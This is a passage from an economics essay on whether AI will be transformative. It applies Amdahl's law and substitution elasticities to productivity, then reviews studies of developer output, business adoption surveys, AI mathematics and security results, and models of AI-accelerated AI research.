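The earlier example of a ten-hour job assumed that AI does its share of the work almost instantly. More generally, if AI speeds up a share *f* of the work *s* times and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

This formula is Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper about splitting calculations among many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds on it to study work that people do with AI. The table shows the results of a hundredfold speed-up and the annual growth it would cause if the gain took 20 years to spread through the economy.

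| Share of work sped up | Rise in output | Growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.8% |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 8.2% |
| 95% | 16.8 times | 15.2% |
| 100% | 100 times | 25.9% |

Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil essay, but it continued for decades. If AI sped up 30 per cent of all work, it would add 1.8 per cent a year for 20 years and then stop adding to growth, so it wouldn't amount to another industrial revolution. Speeding up 80 per cent would produce much faster growth than the Industrial Revolution did, but the total gain would be only about half the tenfold rise in output per person between 1820 and 2010. To match that rise, AI would have to speed up about 91 per cent of all work.

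Automating the last 5 per cent would multiply output by six. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) attributes this increase to removing the final bottlenecks.

Even the smaller gains might not add to ordinary growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric light, antibiotics and the internet did not raise that long-run rate. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent. AI could likewise help sustain that rate without raising it.

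### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes that people whose work AI takes over move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well. If they can't, the gain is smaller. Jones calculates that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he treats as half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 per cent, whereas under the formula it would nearly double.

The result also depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is 0, inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so a factory with a million spare wheels and ten frames can make only ten bicycles. When *σ* is between 0 and 1, extra wheels raise output, but only up to a limit, however many there are. If AI supplies unlimited amounts of a share *f* of the inputs and the supply of everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of (1 − *f*)<sup>−*σ*/(1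 − *σ*)</sup>. When *f* is one half, an elasticity of 0.2 gives Jones's 19 per cent increase and an elasticity of 0.5 gives a doubling.

Firms can also reorganise work to avoid the slow step. An insurer might let AI settle small claims without human review and accept a few wrong payments. This would increase the share of work that AI speeds up. Extra checking has the opposite effect, because if somebody must read everything the AI writes, the reading takes up part of the time saved.

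People may also take on more work. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson argued in response to Amdahl's law that people with faster computers tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. A company with cheap AI might test a hundred designs instead of one, and a calculation of how fast it could do the original job wouldn't include the improvement in the product.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) are less optimistic about new tasks. When every task is essential, each new one is another possible bottleneck. They therefore assume that the set of tasks is fixed and that people invent new ways of doing them. Farmers, for example, have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox, and now with a GPS-guided tractor.

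They estimate that past productivity growth in the US depended mostly on increasing the share of tasks that were automated. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, 87 per cent of the growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They also simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, and incomes in the model go to infinity around 2060. These results are preliminary and rest partly on ChatGPT's answers about when firms automated each task.

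In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. He expects faster growth because he thinks AI will be more general and automation will come sooner. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will soon acquire the abilities it lacks.

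### More code than software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because generative AI has advanced further there than in other industries and programmers leave records of every stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

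The tools included autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the effect of using all of them.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
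| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers made 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. By Amdahl's formula, a 17-fold speed-up in writing code would raise final output 1.3 times if writing code were about a quarter of the work of releasing software, with reviewing, testing and deciding what to build making up most of the rest. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

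The extra releases may not have benefited many users. Releases of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces studied, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

The study could miss some of the benefit because it excludes software that companies write for their own use, measures quality only indirectly, and counts releases without measuring how much each one contains. Release counts are still much better evidence than lines of code, which would suggest that software production had already changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

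### Adoption and productivity across the economy

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely because the surveys measure different things. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks. The share using AI rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Most of the increase came after early May. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December until then.

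These figures count a shop with two employees the same as a company with 20,000. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) charted later data. Over six recent surveys, an average of 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 per cent of those with 20 to 49. He warns against comparing these numbers with earlier ones. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about any business function.

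Workers may also use AI at firms that are not counted as users. In another survey, about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Surveys of senior managers give higher figures still. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI.

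Most of this use is shallow. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but usage averaged only an hour and a half a week. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had taken part in its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI, but only 18 per cent of the users had fully integrated it into their main operations. Owners who attend such a programme aren't typical, so the 86 per cent figure is a poor guide to small firms in general. The gap between using AI and fully integrating it is more informative.

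Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The researchers didn't measure profits, but a firm with unchanged productivity and staffing is unlikely to have profited much from AI. The small-business owners were more positive. Of those who used AI, 93 per cent said it had helped their business and 84 per cent said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce. Both surveys could be right, since a tool that saves an owner two hours of paperwork a week is useful but may have too small an effect on the firm's output to notice.

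Executives surveyed expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a per cent a year. That gain is worthwhile, but it is a fraction of ordinary growth and far below "transformative" on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The executives answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so their answers reflect weaker systems. Electricity also had a slow start. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and Jones notes that electrification took about fifty years to transform factories and cities.

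### Mathematical results and who checks them

The effects on mathematics have come faster. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists recent results from several companies. OpenAI's systems constructed a proof that solutions can break down in finite time in a version of the Navier–Stokes problem where an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI also generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Another AI-assisted result is a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of what quantum computers can speed up.

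These results differ in how thoroughly people have checked them. The proposed proof of the conjecture and many of the manuscripts are in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every logical step, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI or search a long argument for mistakes. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different statement.

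Other results have no such guarantee. Genewein and colleagues mention "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. A correct refutation would overturn much of theoretical computer science, but nobody should rely on these candidates yet.

Formal checking removes one bottleneck in mathematics but leaves others. A program can show that hundreds of theorems are true without showing which ones matter, and mathematicians read no faster than before. Jones makes the same point about computers, which do matrix calculations very quickly while people still decide which ones to do. The delay is longer in medicine. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI systems that propose new uses for existing drugs, but doctors must still test the drugs on patients and wait for the results.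 Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that producing new findings isn't the bottleneck in science at all.

The change in mathematics may already be large and irreversible enough to count as transformative in the narrow sense, limited to one field. Its effects outside mathematics are still far smaller than those of nuclear power or weapons. GDP is a poor measure of what may follow. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than faster growth, and such a gain might begin with research that barely affects current output.

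Falling costs could increase AI's effects even if it gained no new abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year, though they say this could be wrong by a large factor. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", because mental work that AI can do would become a cheap, standard product, as cloth did. Tasks that still need people would then, they say, become the economic bottlenecks. Their argument supports Martin's claim that a system without AGI's full range of abilities could change society.

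### Security, where weak links help the attacker

According to Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that AI autonomously found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The AI also drafted repairs.

Defenders benefit only after people have reviewed the repairs and installed them on the affected machines. Attackers can skip these human stages, which are like the ones that hold back software releases. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can break the whole chain. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

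Missing milestones also limit harm less in security than in most fields. Finding a flaw doesn't require months of experience in one job, and a program can often check immediately whether an attempt has worked. Current training is best suited to tasks of this kind. An incomplete system could therefore come closer to the nuclear level of "transformative" in security than in ordinary business. Like nuclear weapons, it would change what governments fear and prepare for without raising economic output. No AI-assisted attack has yet had consequences on that scale.

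Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is how much it can change in the world. A system's power depends on the access people give it, and businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without oversight. This is a good reason to doubt that a more capable model will automatically be dangerous in a company's hands. The argument applies less to criminals and hostile governments, who have no interest in limiting what their tools can do to others.

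### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies report that AI has had large effects on their own work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the figures. Anthropic's researchers estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Lines of code added per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

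None of these numbers measures research progress directly. Lines of code rose far more than finished software in Demirer and colleagues' study, and spending more on AI shows only that a company expects it to be useful. People can also misjudge their own productivity. In a survey by METR, technical workers put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times, but a randomised trial in 2025 had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 19 per cent. A comparison of research decisions is more relevant. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models, though this is also Anthropic's own result.

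Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the effect is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay the same. They trace how a gain in AI ability leads to further gains, measuring ability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests.

1. Suppose researchers make their algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. Past data suggest that this raises the next model's index by about 0.065 points.
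2. The better model makes research more productive. If each point on the index adds 15 per cent to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1 per cent.
3. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled annually. So 1 per cent more effort should produce about 1 per cent more efficiency, and the loop starts again at full strength.

The threshold is therefore about 15 per cent per point. Below that, each cycle of the loop produces less than the one before, and the acceleration fades out.

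Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI coding tools was doubtful. If Anthropic's researchers really became four times as productive over those 16 points, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point (1.09<sup>16</sup> ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining.

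This is a rough calculation. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each point has been growing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold. The threshold itself could be higher or lower, because AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI.

### Whether two kinds of improvement can keep up

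Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a less definite conclusion with a different model, in which people must do some research tasks and AI can do a growing share of the rest. Progress can come from greater capability, which lets AI do more kinds of task, or from greater efficiency, which lets the same computers do more of the tasks AI can already do.

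An explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability, with a return above 1 on each, meaning that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles what that kind of improvement contributes. If AI systems become more efficient without gaining new capabilities, they produce a huge surplus of some kinds of work while everyone waits for people to do the rest. A fixed number of computers must cover more and more tasks if the systems gain capabilities without becoming more efficient.

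Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability, with an uncertainty range of 0.60 to 8.22, and at 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, so either could fall below 1. In simulations that draw values from these ranges, an explosion happens 49 per cent of the time. The speed of efficiency gains matters most. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but it happens in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest gains.

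The result is relevant to Martin's argument because AI in this model never takes over every research task and only has to keep reducing the share that people must do. How much a given reduction helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, and tasks must be done in fixed proportions, research can reach at most ten times its original speed. With the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit is more than 360 times. A missing ability could therefore be a serious obstacle or a minor one, depending on the elasticity, which economists can estimate only roughly.

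The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, while Tadepalli asks where it would lead if capability and efficiency kept improving at their recent rates. Tadepalli also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training new models. Such shortages would make an explosion less likely.

### Slow adoption or fast research

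Narayanan and Kapoor think that even AGI would have no immediate effect on the economy, because companies would still have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments would have to adapt their laws. These changes took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. The Manhattan Project aimed at a nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate effects, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. Like Martin, they expect AI's transformative effects to begin long before it is humanlike in every way, because its abilities are so uneven.

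The adoption figures mostly fit their view. The share of US businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points in eleven months, which is fast, but few firms appear to have rebuilt their work around it. These systems still need people to make up for the abilities they lack, and some of the delay may come from those missing abilities rather than from the firms, so the figures can't show that rebuilding will always take decades.

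The opposing case is that AI will itself develop the capabilities it lacks. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that if AI could do all the work of AI research, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The report estimates that software improvements had been halving the computing needed for a given result about every six months with humans doing the research. It concludes that automated researchers could produce dramatically better systems within months, without new computer chips.

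Forethought names two main obstacles to AI self-improvement. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training a new model can take months. It expects better algorithms to reduce the computing power that experiments and training need, which would ease both limits. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI research has other bottlenecks, such as collecting data from people and the physical world, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong about self-improvement and want early warning systems for it.

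Forethought's argument assumes complete automation, so it doesn't explain how a system with missing abilities would reach it. Current agents can do the engineering for a research project but are poor at judging which results are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues think the most likely acceleration is narrow, in skills that a program can score, such as making training cheaper. A system that improved in this way might become extremely good at raising benchmark scores without discovering how a model could learn efficiently in a new environment.

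A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. An automated researcher trying to improve a score might discover a method that lets a model update its own weights during use. That would address the main obstacle to cumulative learning. It could also speed up adoption, because a model that learned on the job would need less help from the people who now adapt AI to each workplace.

Better AI research wouldn't remove every delay. Drug trials would still take time, and voters and governments could still refuse permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI progress still requires more computing power, such opposition could slow AI research as well as the spread of AI through the economy.
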